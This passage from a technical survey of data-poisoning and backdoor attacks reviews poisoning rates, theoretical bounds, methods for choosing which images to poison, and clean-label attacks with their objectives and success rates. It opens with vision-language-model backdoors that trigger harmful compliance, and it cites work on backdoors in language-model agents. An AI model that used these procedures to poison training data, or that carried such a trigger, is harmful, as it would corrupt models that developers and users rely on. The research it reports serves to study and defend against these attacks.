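| Obey harmful requests | 32% → 100% | 95% → 96% | 31% → 66% |
| Call a car a banana | 17% → 72% | 70% → 78% | 25% → 68% |
| Describe the Mona Lisa | 1% → 65% | 94% → 98% | 9% → 92% |

With 1 percent of the training data poisoned, the patch failed almost completely. Even the 32 percent success rate on harmful requests owes little to the patch, since the same model complied with 26 percent of them with no trigger present. With 5 percent poisoned, ten of the fifteen combinations passed 90 percent success and the other five reached 65 to 78 percent. There are no results for poisoning rates in between, so the patch could begin to work either below or above 3 percent.

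The patch in these tests was a 30-pixel-wide square of random noise that appeared in a different place in each image, which makes it a less consistent cue than a patch in a fixed corner. The benchmark's explanation for Blended's success is that it changes a large area, and maps of the model's attention suggest that part of the overlay is enough to trigger the backdoor. Blended's advantage shrank on Qwen, where it succeeded between 30 and 72 percent of the time at 1 percent.

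More training also helped. When training ran for five epochs instead of the two used in the main experiments, still at a 1 percent poisoning rate, success with the patch rose quickly for behaviours that concern the wording of the answer. It stayed unreliable for those that require the model to misperceive the picture. At a 5 percent poisoning rate, success on the Mona Lisa behaviour rose from 60 percent with the image-processing part frozen to 98 percent with the whole model trainable. The finding that 1 percent is too little therefore applies to this patch and training recipe, not to vision-language models in general.

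Written triggers were much stronger. At the 1 percent poisoning rate, a single odd word in the instruction triggered four of the five behaviours nearly 100 percent of the time. When the poisoned examples contained both a word and a patch, LLaVA learned to respond only to the word. The word alone triggered the refusal behaviour every time, and the patch alone never did. Both cues predicted the poisoned answer equally well, and the model learned the easier one.

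### Share or number

Experiments on language models suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. The 250-document result mentioned earlier comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). *SilentCall* (2026) studies language models that operate software tools. In the 161 training runs it describes, no model learned a backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up almost half of the data.

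The equivalent experiment on images would add clean images to a fixed set of poisoned ones. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues did not do this, but their results allow a rough comparison because Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many training images as CIFAR-100. The success of BadNets appears to depend on the share of images that are poisoned. Poisoning about 0.4 percent gave 37 percent success on both datasets, although that meant 198 images on CIFAR-100 and 398 on Tiny-ImageNet. For Blended, the number of poisoned images appears to matter instead, since about 200 gave 60 percent success on CIFAR-100 and 67 percent on Tiny-ImageNet, and about 400 gave 77 and 79 percent.

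The datasets also differ in image size and number of classes, so either match could be a coincidence. Still, these results don't support the idea that a fixed number of images works for every trigger, and applying the language-model finding to vision models would be a guess.

Theory has not settled the question either. Wang, Kundu and colleagues prove an upper bound on a poisoned model's error on triggered inputs. Leaving out a term that depends on the trigger, it is

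error on triggered inputs ≤ (1/r) × error on the poisoned data as a whole

where r is the poisoning rate. Cutting r to a tenth makes the bound ten times weaker. But a weak guarantee of success is not a proof of failure, and they left open whether an attack can succeed when r shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) showed in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. The attacker needs to know the size of the training data, the bounds on its values and how the victim trains, but does not need to see any of the data. The attacker picks a random direction and places one very large example along it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that direction is almost at right angles to every clean example, so in a linear classifier the effect of the poisoned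 example outweighs the small contributions of all the clean ones in that direction.

The proof requires the poisoned example to be large, and for linear classifiers the required length grows with the number of clean examples. For a dataset with the dimensions of CIFAR-10, the bound is several thousand times the length of the longest clean image, which no real image can reach because pixel values stop at 255. The requirement no longer depends on the size of the dataset if the attacker knows a direction that clean data never use, such as a pixel that is always black. Peinemann and colleagues also report complete success on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at lengths far below their worst-case bounds, but they did not examine whether a developer would notice the example. The proof shows that no minimum share of poisoned data holds for every trigger and every model, but it does not show that one inconspicuous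 photograph is enough.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that if the most efficient learner possible needs n clean examples to classify a particular input correctly, no defence can protect that input once an attacker has poisoned about N/n of the N training examples. The intuition is that n examples drawn at random would then include about one poisoned example, so the learner could not count on getting the clean set it needs. If n is 1,000, the limit is about 0.1 percent of the training data, or 50 examples in a dataset of 50,000 and 500 in a dataset of 500,000. These figures are only orders of magnitude because the conjecture leaves out a constant factor.

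The conjecture has been proved for a few simplified tasks. In one, the images are already sorted into k groups and the learner only has to learn each group's name. That takes a number of examples proportional to k, and poisoning a share of the training data proportional to 1/k defeats any defence. The conjecture also implies that inputs that are harder to learn are easier to poison. A handwritten 8, which resembles a 6 or a 9, should be more vulnerable than a 1.

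The conjecture is compatible with the language-model results because it concerns the best possible defence against an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data, whereas the 250 documents worked against ordinary training. A developer who collects ten times as much clean data and trains as before may gain nothing, since the new examples do not contain the trigger and so cannot train the model to ignore it. The extra data can help if the developer also uses a suitable defence, such as training many models on separate parts of the dataset and taking a majority vote, because a fixed number of poisoned examples can then corrupt only a few of the votes.

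### Why overall accuracy is harder to damage

Indiscriminate poisoning lacks the main advantage of a backdoor because it has to make the model fail on ordinary images, and the clean training data contain many correctly labelled examples of those. If an attacker mislabels 3 percent of the CIFAR-10 training set evenly across the classes, each class still has correct labels on 4,850 of its 5,000 training images. A network that learns the majority pattern in the dog class, for example, will still recognise dogs in new images.

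Concentrating the poison in one class does not reduce overall accuracy much. An attacker could poison 1,500 images in a single class, leaving it with 3,500 correct examples. Even if the network then failed on every image of that class, it would lose only 10 points of overall accuracy, provided that its answers on the other classes stayed the same.

More sophisticated attacks compute the poisoned examples instead of just swapping labels, but they also have to affect many test images at once. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) uses this point to argue against applying the lethal dose conjecture to overall accuracy. Examples that corrupt the prediction on one input may not affect another, so the attacker cannot assume that one small set will work for all of them.

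Simple models can still lose accuracy. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) tests an attack on logistic regression, a linear classifier, with tabular data. On the Banknote dataset, accuracy fell by up to 29 percentage points, and the loss kept growing with the budget. On Spambase, a collection of emails, most of the loss had occurred by a budget of 5 percent. On Smarket, accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points, but the clean model was right only 51 percent of the time, so there was little accuracy to lose. The size of the loss evidently depends on the dataset. Even the 5 percent budget is above the range that Grosse and colleagues wanted researchers to study.

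Neural networks have been a harder target. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), by Lu, Kamath and Yu, reports that two of the approaches it compares are ineffective against them. It also notes that many earlier methods compute poisoned examples one at a time, which can take prohibitively long on a full training set, though tests on small datasets can hide the problem. Lu, Kamath and Yu designed their attack to avoid this delay by generating the examples in coordinated batches.

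The largest indiscriminate attacks alter most or all of the training set. In *Deferred Poisoning* (2026), He, Tian and colleagues assume access to the whole training set and compare several ways of adding slight noise to the images. With changes of up to 8 steps per pixel, an earlier method cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 89 percent to 27 percent. With changes of up to 3 steps, the classifier still scored 87 percent.

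Their own method aims to produce a model that passes its tests but fails when its inputs are mildly disturbed. On CIFAR-10 the attack was only partly hidden, since accuracy on clean images fell from 89 to 75 percent, a drop that many developers would notice. But when they added random noise to the test images, the poisoned classifier scored 45 percent, compared with 80 percent for the clean one.

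## Choosing which images to poison

How well a backdoor works can depend heavily on which images the attacker picks, even with the same trigger and the same number of poisoned images. Yang and colleagues put a BadNets patch on 20 of CIFAR-10's training images. The backdoor worked on 81 percent of triggered test images when they picked the 20 at random, and on 98 percent when they used their own selection method, DFCS.

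Part of the reason is probably that some images make the network depend on the trigger more than others do. If a photograph of a bird already looks a little like an airplane, the network can fit the false label "airplane" partly from the picture itself. With a close-up of a frog, it has to rely mostly on the trigger patch.

Poisoned images can also be too similar to each other. If they all show cars, the network can lower its loss by predicting "airplane" only when the patch is on something with wheels, and that rule may fail when the patch appears on a cat.

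### Images that the network keeps forgetting

Most selection methods score each image separately and poison those with the best scores. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early one, the filtering-and-updating strategy (FUS). It scores each poisoned image by its number of "forgetting events", the times during training when the network stops giving the image the attacker's label after having learned to do so.

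In a test on CIFAR-10, 66 percent of the poisoned images had no forgetting events, 17 percent had one, and the rest had at least two. Xia and colleagues then removed some of the poisoned images and trained again. Removing the 40 percent with the fewest forgetting events barely weakened the backdoor, whereas removing images at random weakened it even when only a few were removed.

FUS searches for the images a network forgets most often, using a pool no larger than the number of images to be poisoned. It trains a network on the pool and the clean data, replaces the less-forgotten half of the pool with random candidates, and repeats this ten times. Putting the trigger on a huge number of images, training once, and keeping the most forgotten doesn't work well, because a network that sees many triggered images learns the trigger too easily to forget them. When Xia and colleagues added more triggered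 images, the number forgotten more than once stayed about the same.

That means training a network ten times to choose one set of images. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks*, shortened the search with a second score:

γ(x) = ‖∇L(x + k) − ∇L(x)‖

Here k is the trigger, and ∇L(x) describes how the loss responds to small changes in the pixels of image x. A low γ means adding the trigger changes this response very little. The score is useful for discarding bad candidates but not for picking the best ones. The 500 images with the lowest γ made a weaker backdoor than 500 random images, while 500 drawn at random from the lowest 5,000 made a stronger one. Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety among the lowest-scoring images.

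Their improved method, FUS++, combines the two scores. With a budget of 500 images on CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

1. Add triggered, relabelled copies of 500 random images to the clean data, and train a network on the result.
2. Use that network to compute γ for each candidate, and keep the 5,000 candidates with the lowest values.
3. Draw a new pool of 500 at random from those 5,000.
4. Train a second network from scratch with this pool, counting the forgetting events for each poisoned image.
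5. Replace the least-forgotten images with new random candidates. At the published settings, this replaces a tenth of the pool, or 50 images.

Li and colleagues call this budget a mixing ratio of 0.01 because they divide the 500 poisoned images by the 50,000 clean ones. They tested the chosen images on victim models trained in 16 ways, pairing each of four networks with four combinations of optimiser, learning rate and batch size. The average success rate was 0.923 with FUS++ and 0.871 with random choice.

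FUS++ averaged 0.923, the same as plain FUS, but needed two rounds of training instead of 15. In one of the 16 set-ups, FUS++ did slightly worse than choosing images at random.

FUS tends to pick images from classes that resemble the target. When the target was "truck", it chose automobiles most often. But this preference does not explain its success, because random samples with the same mix of classes did no better than ordinary random samples.

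### Scores that disagree

Zhu and colleagues select images by setting two goals against each other in a surrogate model. Their method, LPS, solves

min over θ, max over m: Σᵢ [(1 − mᵢ) L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + mᵢ L(f(x̃ᵢ; θ), t)]

where mᵢ is 1 if the attacker poisons image i and 0 otherwise, x̃ᵢ is the triggered version of the image, and t is the target label. The surrogate trains on the current selection for one pass through the data, which lowers the total loss. LPS then computes how much poisoning each image would raise the loss, and selects the highest scorers from every class except the target. After 15 rounds it stops. The idea is that if a network can learn the trigger from hard examples, the trigger will also work on easy ones.

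Poisoning the same number of images from each class makes the attack more successful. In one test with BadNets and 108 poisoned images, LPS reached 81 percent attack success. This fell to 75 percent when LPS could also select images from the target class, and to 71 percent when it no longer had to take equal numbers from the classes.

Zhu and colleagues observed that LPS tends to select clear pictures with distinctive features, which a network remembers easily. FUS selects almost the opposite kind. Each method beat random selection in its own paper, so probably neither has found the one property that makes an image worth poisoning.

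Another method picks ambiguous images. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2023) trains a surrogate model on clean data and chooses images that this model gives similar probabilities of belonging to the true class and the target class. These images lie near the boundary between the two classes, where poison should be harder to detect. With 0.2 percent of CIFAR-10 poisoned and no defence in place, choosing these images instead of random ones lowered the success rate of BadNets from 99.9 to 93.6 percent and that of Blended from 89.7 to 86.5 percent. The chosen images did better than random ones in most tests with a defence.

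That loss of strength fits the idea that a network relies less on the trigger when the image already resembles the target class. He and colleagues reach a similar conclusion mathematically for a simple linear classifier with one poisoned example. In their analysis, an example closer to the centre of its true class makes a stronger backdoor but is easier to detect.

Four other methods use different signals:

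- RD, from Wu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Computation and Data Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, measures the distance between a surrogate's prediction and the target label.
- HFE measures the high-frequency content of an image, meaning its fine texture and sharp edges. It doesn't require any training.
- PFS compares an image's features with and without the trigger. It keeps images whose features change little, then samples from them at random for variety.
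- IFS, from Wei, He and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-Based Fair Selection for Sample-Discriminative Backdoor Attack*, uses influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how a single training example affects a model's behaviour. It scores each triggered image by its estimated contribution to the attack and keeps the classes balanced.

### Covering the data instead of ranking it

The failure of the 500 lowest-γ images points to a general problem with ranking, because images with similar scores may resemble each other. DFCS, published in August 2026, divides the candidates into one group for each image the attacker will poison, then takes one image from each group without scoring any of them.

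DFCS chooses from all the training images outside the target class. It passes each one through DINOv3, a fixed, publicly available network that turns image i into a list of numbers hᵢ, called its features. Similar images get similar features. DFCS then uses the standard k-means algorithm to sort the images by their features into B groups, where B is the poisoning budget, and picks the image nearest the centre of each group. It uses neither the trigger nor the victim's model, so an attacker can use the same images with any trigger.

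The aim is to choose a set S that makes the coverage error small:

Δ(S) = (1/|C|) Σ_{i in C} min_{s in S} ‖hᵢ − hₛ‖²

This is the average squared distance from each candidate in the pool C to the nearest chosen image.

Suppose an attacker can poison three of twelve candidate images, each described by a single number. Eight are cars, with values 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2. Two are cats, both at 10, and two are frogs, both at 20. A scoring method might rank three cars highest, at 0, 1 and 2. The cats are then 8 away from the nearest chosen image and the frogs 18 away, so the coverage error, the average squared distance to the nearest chosen image, is (2 × 64 + 2 × 324) / 12, or about 65. DFCS would choose a car at 1, a cat and a frog, which gives an error of 4/12, or about 0.3. Random choice would include all three kinds only about 15 percent of the time.

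Yang and colleagues support this approach with a mathematical bound on the difference between how strongly the chosen images push the model toward the backdoor and the average push from all the candidates if the attacker could poison every one. The bound is the sum of two terms. The first grows with the coverage error, because images far from every chosen image might have pushed the model differently. The second grows when the groups have unequal sizes, because each chosen image counts equally in training, however many candidates it represents.

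In the example, the covering set does much better on the first term but worse on the second, because its one car represents two thirds of the candidates but makes up only one third of the poison. Yang and colleagues measure this mismatch by summing the absolute differences between w and 1/B, where w is the share of candidates that a chosen image represents. The total is 0.67 for the covering set and 0.33 for the three cars. K-means targets only the coverage term, although in tests on CIFAR-10 DFCS had the lowest average values for both terms.

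The bound is a weak argument for DFCS by itself. It describes a small change to a model with fixed parameters, and assumes that images with similar features have similar effects. It also treats the average effect of all the candidates as the ideal, but the best set of 20 images may have a different effect from that average.

### How DFCS compares with the other methods

The experimental evidence is stronger. Yang and colleagues tested the BadNets and Blended triggers on three datasets, running each method five times in each setting. They poisoned 20 images in CIFAR-10 for each trigger. In Tiny-ImageNet they poisoned 150 images for BadNets and 100 for Blended, and in Imagenette they poisoned 23 for BadNets and 94 for Blended. The success rates in the table are averages over the six combinations of trigger and dataset.

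| Method | What it looks for | Average success | Selection time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | 83.4% | Under 1 second |
| FUS | Frequent forgetting | 87.6% | 59 minutes |
| HFE | Fine detail | 87.8% | 2 seconds |
| PFS | Features that change little with the trigger | 88.2% | 43 seconds |
| IFS | Estimated contribution to the attack | 89.1% | 47 minutes |
| RD | Distance from the target label | 91.1% | 6 minutes |
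| DFCS | Coverage of the candidates | 96.3% | 21 seconds |

DFCS came first in all six settings, beating the strongest rival in each by 2.4 to 8.7 percentage points, or 4.60 on average. Clean accuracy stayed close to that of an unpoisoned model. The comparison leaves out LPS and FUS++, so it doesn't establish that DFCS is the best method available.

In further tests with BadNets on CIFAR-10, random images with the same mix of classes as the DFCS set did 11 points worse than that set, so class balance alone does not explain its advantage. Choosing a random image from each DFCS group did 7.4 points worse. By subtraction, about 10 points of the 17-point gain over random choice come from spreading the poison across the groups, and about 7 come from choosing the most typical image in each.

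When forming the groups, choosing a varied set of images helps only if the images are also fairly typical. An alternative method called k-center minimises the distance to the worst-covered candidate instead of the average distance, which can use up the budget on unusual images. It succeeded only about 51 percent of the time, far less often than random choice.

Coverage may still not fully explain the gap in success. The DFCS set's coverage error was only 14 percent lower than that of the random images with the same class mix, which is a small difference to account for an 11-point gap. Typical images may help for some reason that the coverage formula doesn't measure.

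### How much selection adds as the budget grows

The table shows how the benefit changes with the poisoning budget in Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, measured as the difference from random choice in percentage points.

| Poisoned images | LPS, BadNets | LPS, Blended | FUS, BadNets | FUS, Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 |
| 54 | +4.0 | +6.2 | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| 108 | +13.8 | +14.0 | +2.1 | +0.5 |
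| 216 | +4.1 | +11.5 | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| 432 | +2.4 | +8.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

LPS helps most at intermediate poisoning budgets, which are large enough to plant a backdoor but too small for random choice to work well. Most of the FUS differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Selection can add only a few percentage points when success is already near 100 percent, but an attacker may care more about how many fewer poisoned images it requires. In Xia and colleagues' tests, 1,000 images chosen by FUS gave 98.0 percent success, while 1,750 random ones gave 97.0 percent. They estimated that FUS needed 25 to 53 percent fewer poisoned images than random choice for the same success on CIFAR-10. Xia and colleagues added their poisoned images to the clean set, whereas Zhu and colleagues replaced the originals, which may be one reason FUS did less well in the later tests.

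The published comparison of DFCS across budgets covers only 17 to 20 images. DFCS led throughout that range, but this is little evidence of how it would perform with larger budgets.

Comparing gains across papers is risky because their random baselines differ so much. On CIFAR-10, BadNets succeeded 81 percent of the time with 20 randomly chosen images in Yang and colleagues' tests, but 1 percent of the time with 27 in Zhu and colleagues' tests. That gap, whatever its cause, is far larger than the gain from any selection method.

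### Changing the model, trigger or training

The gains mostly remain when the model changes. DFCS succeeded at least 97 percent of the time on three convolutional networks and 90 percent of the time on a small transformer. In black-box tests on CIFAR-10, where the victim's model or training settings could differ from those used in the search, FUS reduced the number of poisoned images needed by 14 to 59 percent.

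The victim's training settings matter more. DFCS succeeded 93 to 98 percent of the time when the victim used the common SGD optimiser, but 86 to 92 percent of the time with Adam, another optimiser.

Images selected for one trigger may not work well with another. Li and colleagues found that images FUS selected for a Hello Kitty overlay also worked with other triggers, but those it selected for a picture of a rainbow-coloured tube did not transfer well. The benefit of LPS also depends on the attack. With 398 poisoned images on Tiny-ImageNet, it added 15 points to Blended and only 1 point to BadNets.

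There is less evidence on data augmentation. According to Li and colleagues, the paper that introduced PFS found that FUS is weaker when the victim transforms the training images differently than the attacker did when training the surrogate. DFCS doesn't train a surrogate, so it should avoid that problem. But when Yang and colleagues tested different training strategies, they varied the optimiser, learning rate, batch size and learning-rate schedule, not the augmentation.

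Selection also makes an attack more predictable. With BadNets on Imagenette, random choice averaged 68 percent success with a standard deviation of 15 points, compared with 96 percent and 2 points for DFCS. The target class also mattered. When the target on CIFAR-10 was "frog", random choice succeeded about 45 percent of the time and DFCS about 89 percent. Xia and colleagues found that, for the same computing time, the best of three FUS selections outperformed the best of 30 random ones.

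All these methods become less useful if the attacker can choose from only part of the training set. When Li and colleagues limited the attacker to a quarter of CIFAR-10, FUS's average lead over random choice fell from 5.2 points to 2.6, and FUS++'s fell to about 1. Someone who uploads photographs for a developer to scrape may be even worse off, because they can choose only from their own pictures and have little idea what else the developer will collect.

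## Optimised triggers and correctly labelled poison

An attacker who uploads photographs for a developer to collect usually can't control the labels, and mislabelled images are the easiest poison for a person to spot. Clean-label attacks, which use only correctly labelled images, avoid both problems but need far more images if the trigger is an ordinary one. Zeng and colleagues put a BadNets patch on 25 CIFAR-10 images. The backdoor worked on 88 percent of triggered test images when the poisoned images had false labels, but on only 2.6 percent when the labels were correct. To pass 90 percent with correct labels, they had to poison 70 percent of the target class, or 7 percent of the dataset. At that level, the model's accuracy on clean images of that class had dropped from 94 to around 85 percent.

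The network can recognise a bird without the patch, so it may not learn to rely on the patch. An attacker can get around this by making the bird harder to recognise, or by computing a trigger that the network already associates with birds.

### Making the image harder to classify

Turner and colleagues alter each poisoned image before they add the trigger. Their better method uses an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels that makes a classifier err. Given an image x with the correct label y and a surrogate model with parameters θ, they look for

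x′ = the image within distance ε of x that maximises L(f(x′; θ), y)

The altered image still looks like a bird to a person and keeps its label, but its bird features are harder for the network to detect, so relying on the trigger becomes the easier way to lower the loss. The limit on the size of the change, ε, is 300 in Euclidean distance. If a change of that size were spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value would move by about 5 steps out of 255.

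Their other method uses an image generator to move the bird a fifth of the way toward a picture of another class. It made weaker backdoors, perhaps because the generated images are blurry. A network needs only a weak link between trigger and class to classify a blurry image, and the clear features of a real photograph then override that link. An adversarial perturbation adds features of the wrong class, so the network has to learn the trigger strongly enough to outweigh them. Adding a little random noise strengthened the backdoor and adding a lot weakened it, which fits this explanation.

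With 75 poisoned images, or 0.15 percent of CIFAR-10, the perturbation method succeeded more than 50 percent of the time for half of the ten target classes. This was with a fully visible patch and no data augmentation. With augmentation, a patch in one corner became nearly useless, and Turner and colleagues had to repeat it in all four corners. When they also made the patch faint, the attack needed at least 300 images, or 0.6 percent. An attacker can poison the training data with a faint patch and still use a full-strength one after training. Whenever the faint patch worked more than 20 percent of the time, the full-strength patch almost always worked.

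They also checked that the network relied on the trigger. Its loss on the poisoned images was low during training, but it stayed high throughout on the same images with the trigger removed.

### Making the trigger resemble the target class

Zeng and colleagues argue that earlier clean-label attacks needed so much poison because their triggers had nothing to do with the target class. Their method, Narcissus, computes a faint pattern δ that covers the whole image:

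minimise over δ: Σ L(f(x + δ; θ), t)

The sum runs over the attacker's images of the target class t, and no value in δ may exceed 16 steps. Adding δ makes every bird look more like a bird to the network, whereas Turner and colleagues make a bird look less like one. Such a pattern depends mostly on what the birds have in common, and much less on the network's boundary between birds and other classes, so the attacker doesn't need images of the other classes.

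The surrogate model θ can therefore be trained mostly on data from outside the victim's dataset. To attack CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues trained it on Tiny-ImageNet, then briefly on the target class. They added the trigger pattern δ to a few images of that class and left the labels unchanged. At test time they made the pattern three times as strong, reasoning that people inspect incoming images less carefully than training data.

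The table compares Narcissus with two other attacks at the same budgets. PubFig is a collection of photographs of 83 public figures.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of training set | Share of target class | Narcissus | Label-consistent | BadNets with false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 97% | 3% | 88% |
| PubFig | 3 | 0.024% | about 2% | 99.9% | 0.2% | 0% |
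| Tiny-ImageNet | 50 | 0.05% | 10% | 86% | 2% | 0.4% |

The reported 0.05 percent is correct as a share of the whole training set, but within the target class it means poisoning one bird in 200 on CIFAR-10 and one bullfrog in ten on Tiny-ImageNet. The most striking result is on PubFig, where the attack poisoned only three photographs. Zeng and colleagues attribute this partly to the larger images and partly to faces varying less than objects, which makes it easier to find a pattern that represents one person.

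The results suggest that the pattern does not fool an unpoisoned model, even though it resembles the target class. The success rate listed for a clean CIFAR-10 model is 0.44 percent. The attack also worked when the surrogate and victim were poorly matched, with success ranging from 82 to 100 percent across nine pairings of three network designs. With δ limited to 2 steps instead of 16, success averaged 31 percent.

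### Changing the answer for one image

Feature collision, the targeted method that needs no trigger, comes from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. From a base image b, such as a frog, and a target image g, such as an airplane, they compute the poisoned image

p = the x that minimises ‖F(x) − F(g)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where F(x) stands for the network's features for x. The first term brings p close to the airplane in the network's features, and the second keeps it looking like the frog. The number β sets the balance between them.

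The first experiment tested transfer learning, where the developer takes a finished network, keeps its features fixed and trains only a new final layer. The attack was run separately for each of 1,099 target pictures of dogs and fish, and one poisoned image among 1,801 training images changed the network's answer every time. Fitting the poisoned image tilted the final layer's boundary between the classes by 23 degrees on average, which put the nearby target on the wrong side.

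The attack achieved a perfect score in large part because the final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training images, so it could fit all of them, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues say that an attacker can't generally expect 100 percent success.

When the developer trains every layer, a single poisoned image fails. The early layers change until the poisoned frog has frog features again, while the target airplane keeps its position in feature space. Shafahi and colleagues instead used 50 poisoned images, or 0.1 percent of CIFAR-10, and blended the target into each at 30 percent opacity. The attack worked about 60 percent of the time for one pair of classes. It worked on 70 percent of the airplanes that the network was least sure of, compared with 53 percent of random ones. The attacked network was small, started from pretrained weights, and classified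 only about three quarters of clean test images correctly.

### Matching gradients

*MetaPoison* (2020) was the first clean-label poisoning method to work on deep networks trained from scratch. It simulates a few steps of the victim's training and adjusts the poison according to the outcome. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the full version of MetaPoison takes as much computation on CIFAR-10 as nearly 9,000 passes of ordinary training, and proposes a method that takes less.

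Their method works on the gradient, which lists how the loss on an example changes with each parameter and so sets the direction of each training step. If the attacker could insert the target picture g with the false label t, training would move the parameters toward that wrong answer. A clean-label attacker can't do this, but can alter other images so that training on them moves the parameters in nearly the same direction. Write Δᵢ for the change to poisoned image i. The attacker minimises

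1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where

a = ∇L(f(g; θ), t)

b = Σ ∇L(f(xᵢ + Δᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here a is the gradient the attacker wants, and b is the gradient that the correctly labelled poison produces. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, so the whole expression is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The computation needs only a trained network and the images to be poisoned, not the rest of the dataset.

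Geiping and colleagues prove that if the gradients stay aligned throughout training and the training steps are small enough, ordinary training also lowers the loss on the attacker's false answer. However, the attacker can align the gradients at only one setting of the parameters, and the victim's network passes through many others. In one measured example, the alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but was generally negative on clean data.

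The attack succeeded 90 percent of the time on a ResNet-18 network with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, or 1 percent, and changes of up to 16 steps. On the same network, MetaPoison succeeded 43 percent of the time and the feature-collision objective 1 percent. Augmentation was the main obstacle. In a related test, random cropping and flipping by the victim cut the success rate from 100 to 33 percent, but it recovered to 91 percent when the attacker applied similar changes while computing the poison.

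On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, poisoning 0.05 percent of the images with changes of up to 8 steps succeeded 80 percent of the time. But ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the attack draws all its poison from one of them, so 0.05 percent is about half of an average class. Geiping and colleagues also tested 0.1 percent, which is about a whole class. The success rates come from only ten targets per experiment, each tried on eight newly trained models. In a test on Google's commercial training service, with changes of up to 32 steps, the false label was the model's top answer in one of five runs and among its top five answers in all five.

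### The attacks under common conditions

By 2020, researchers had tested these methods on different networks, with different limits on pixel changes and sometimes on a single pair of classes. Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated four attacks in roughly their original settings, then changed one condition at a time. They also built a benchmark that used the same randomly chosen targets for every attack, limited pixel changes to 8 steps, and tested the attacks on models trained with augmentation and the SGD optimiser.

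The table gives success rates in percent. The last two columns are for benchmark models trained from scratch, with 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and 250 on Tiny-ImageNet. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) introduced the convex polytope attack, which surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned images. Bullseye Polytope is a later variant. The hidden-trigger attack makes poisoned images resemble patched ones in the network's features without showing the patch.

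| Attack | Original setting | With SGD and augmentation | On ResNet-18 | Changes of at most 8 steps | Benchmark, CIFAR-10 | Benchmark, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 51 | 4 | 7 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 12 | 88 | 80 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Label-consistent | 86 | 1 | 80 | 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Hidden trigger | 69 | 11 | 18 | 59 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | – | – | – | – | 2.3 | 44 |
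| Gradient matching | – | – | – | – | 26 | 32 |

Each of the four older attacks worked most of the time in its original setting but almost never in the benchmark. The change that made them fail differed between attacks. Feature collision failed on a modern network, while convex polytope still worked on one but failed with SGD and augmentation. The Tiny-ImageNet figures are less precise than the rest because they come from 25 trials instead of 100.

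The 1 percent result for the label-consistent attack with augmentation is weaker evidence against the attack than it seems, because Schwarzschild and colleagues tested only a patch in one corner. Turner and colleagues had already found that this version fails with augmentation, and had designed a four-corner version to survive it.

Transfer learning made attacks more likely to succeed, but only when the attacker had the victim's own feature network. On CIFAR-10, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85 percent of the time with that network and 8.5 percent of the time when the victim used a different one.

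Part of this criticism does not apply to gradient matching, which worked on models trained from scratch with augmentation. When Geiping and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 benchmark, their single-surrogate version succeeded 30 percent of the time on average across three network designs, close to the 26 percent that Schwarzschild and colleagues found. Its success rate was 45 percent on the design used as the surrogate and 8 percent on VGG11, an older and quite different design. Computing the poison on a mixture of all three designs raised the VGG11 rate to 35 percent.

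*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) then used gradient matching to plant a backdoor. The attack matches the average gradient for many patched images from a source class, labelled as the target class, rather than the gradient for one mislabelled target. The patch never appears in the training data. The attack poisons the images with the largest gradients, and retrains the surrogate several times while computing the poison so that the poison reflects how training on poisoned data changes a model.

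On CIFAR-10, Sleeper Agent's backdoor worked on 25 percent of patched source-class images with 50 poisoned images, 50 percent with 100, 72 percent with 250, 81 percent with 400 and 85 percent with 500. The paper lists 400 images as 0.6 percent of the data, but they make up 0.8 percent. Zeng and colleagues measured 6 percent success for the same attack with 25 images, which fits the trend.

Sleeper Agent and Narcissus showed that clean-label backdoors can work on networks trained from scratch, where the two backdoor attacks in the benchmark had failed. A backdoor also doesn't depend on one exact picture, as feature collision did when it failed on mirrored targets. But the main results for both methods come from tests that allowed changes of up to 16 steps, twice the benchmark's limit, so their success rates aren't comparable with those in the table.

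### Eminence and the claim of 0.01 percent

In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) report that their attack, Eminence, achieves at least 90 percent success with at most 0.01 percent of the data poisoned. That is 5 images on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and 10 on Tiny-ImageNet. The attack has one version with false labels and another with correct ones.

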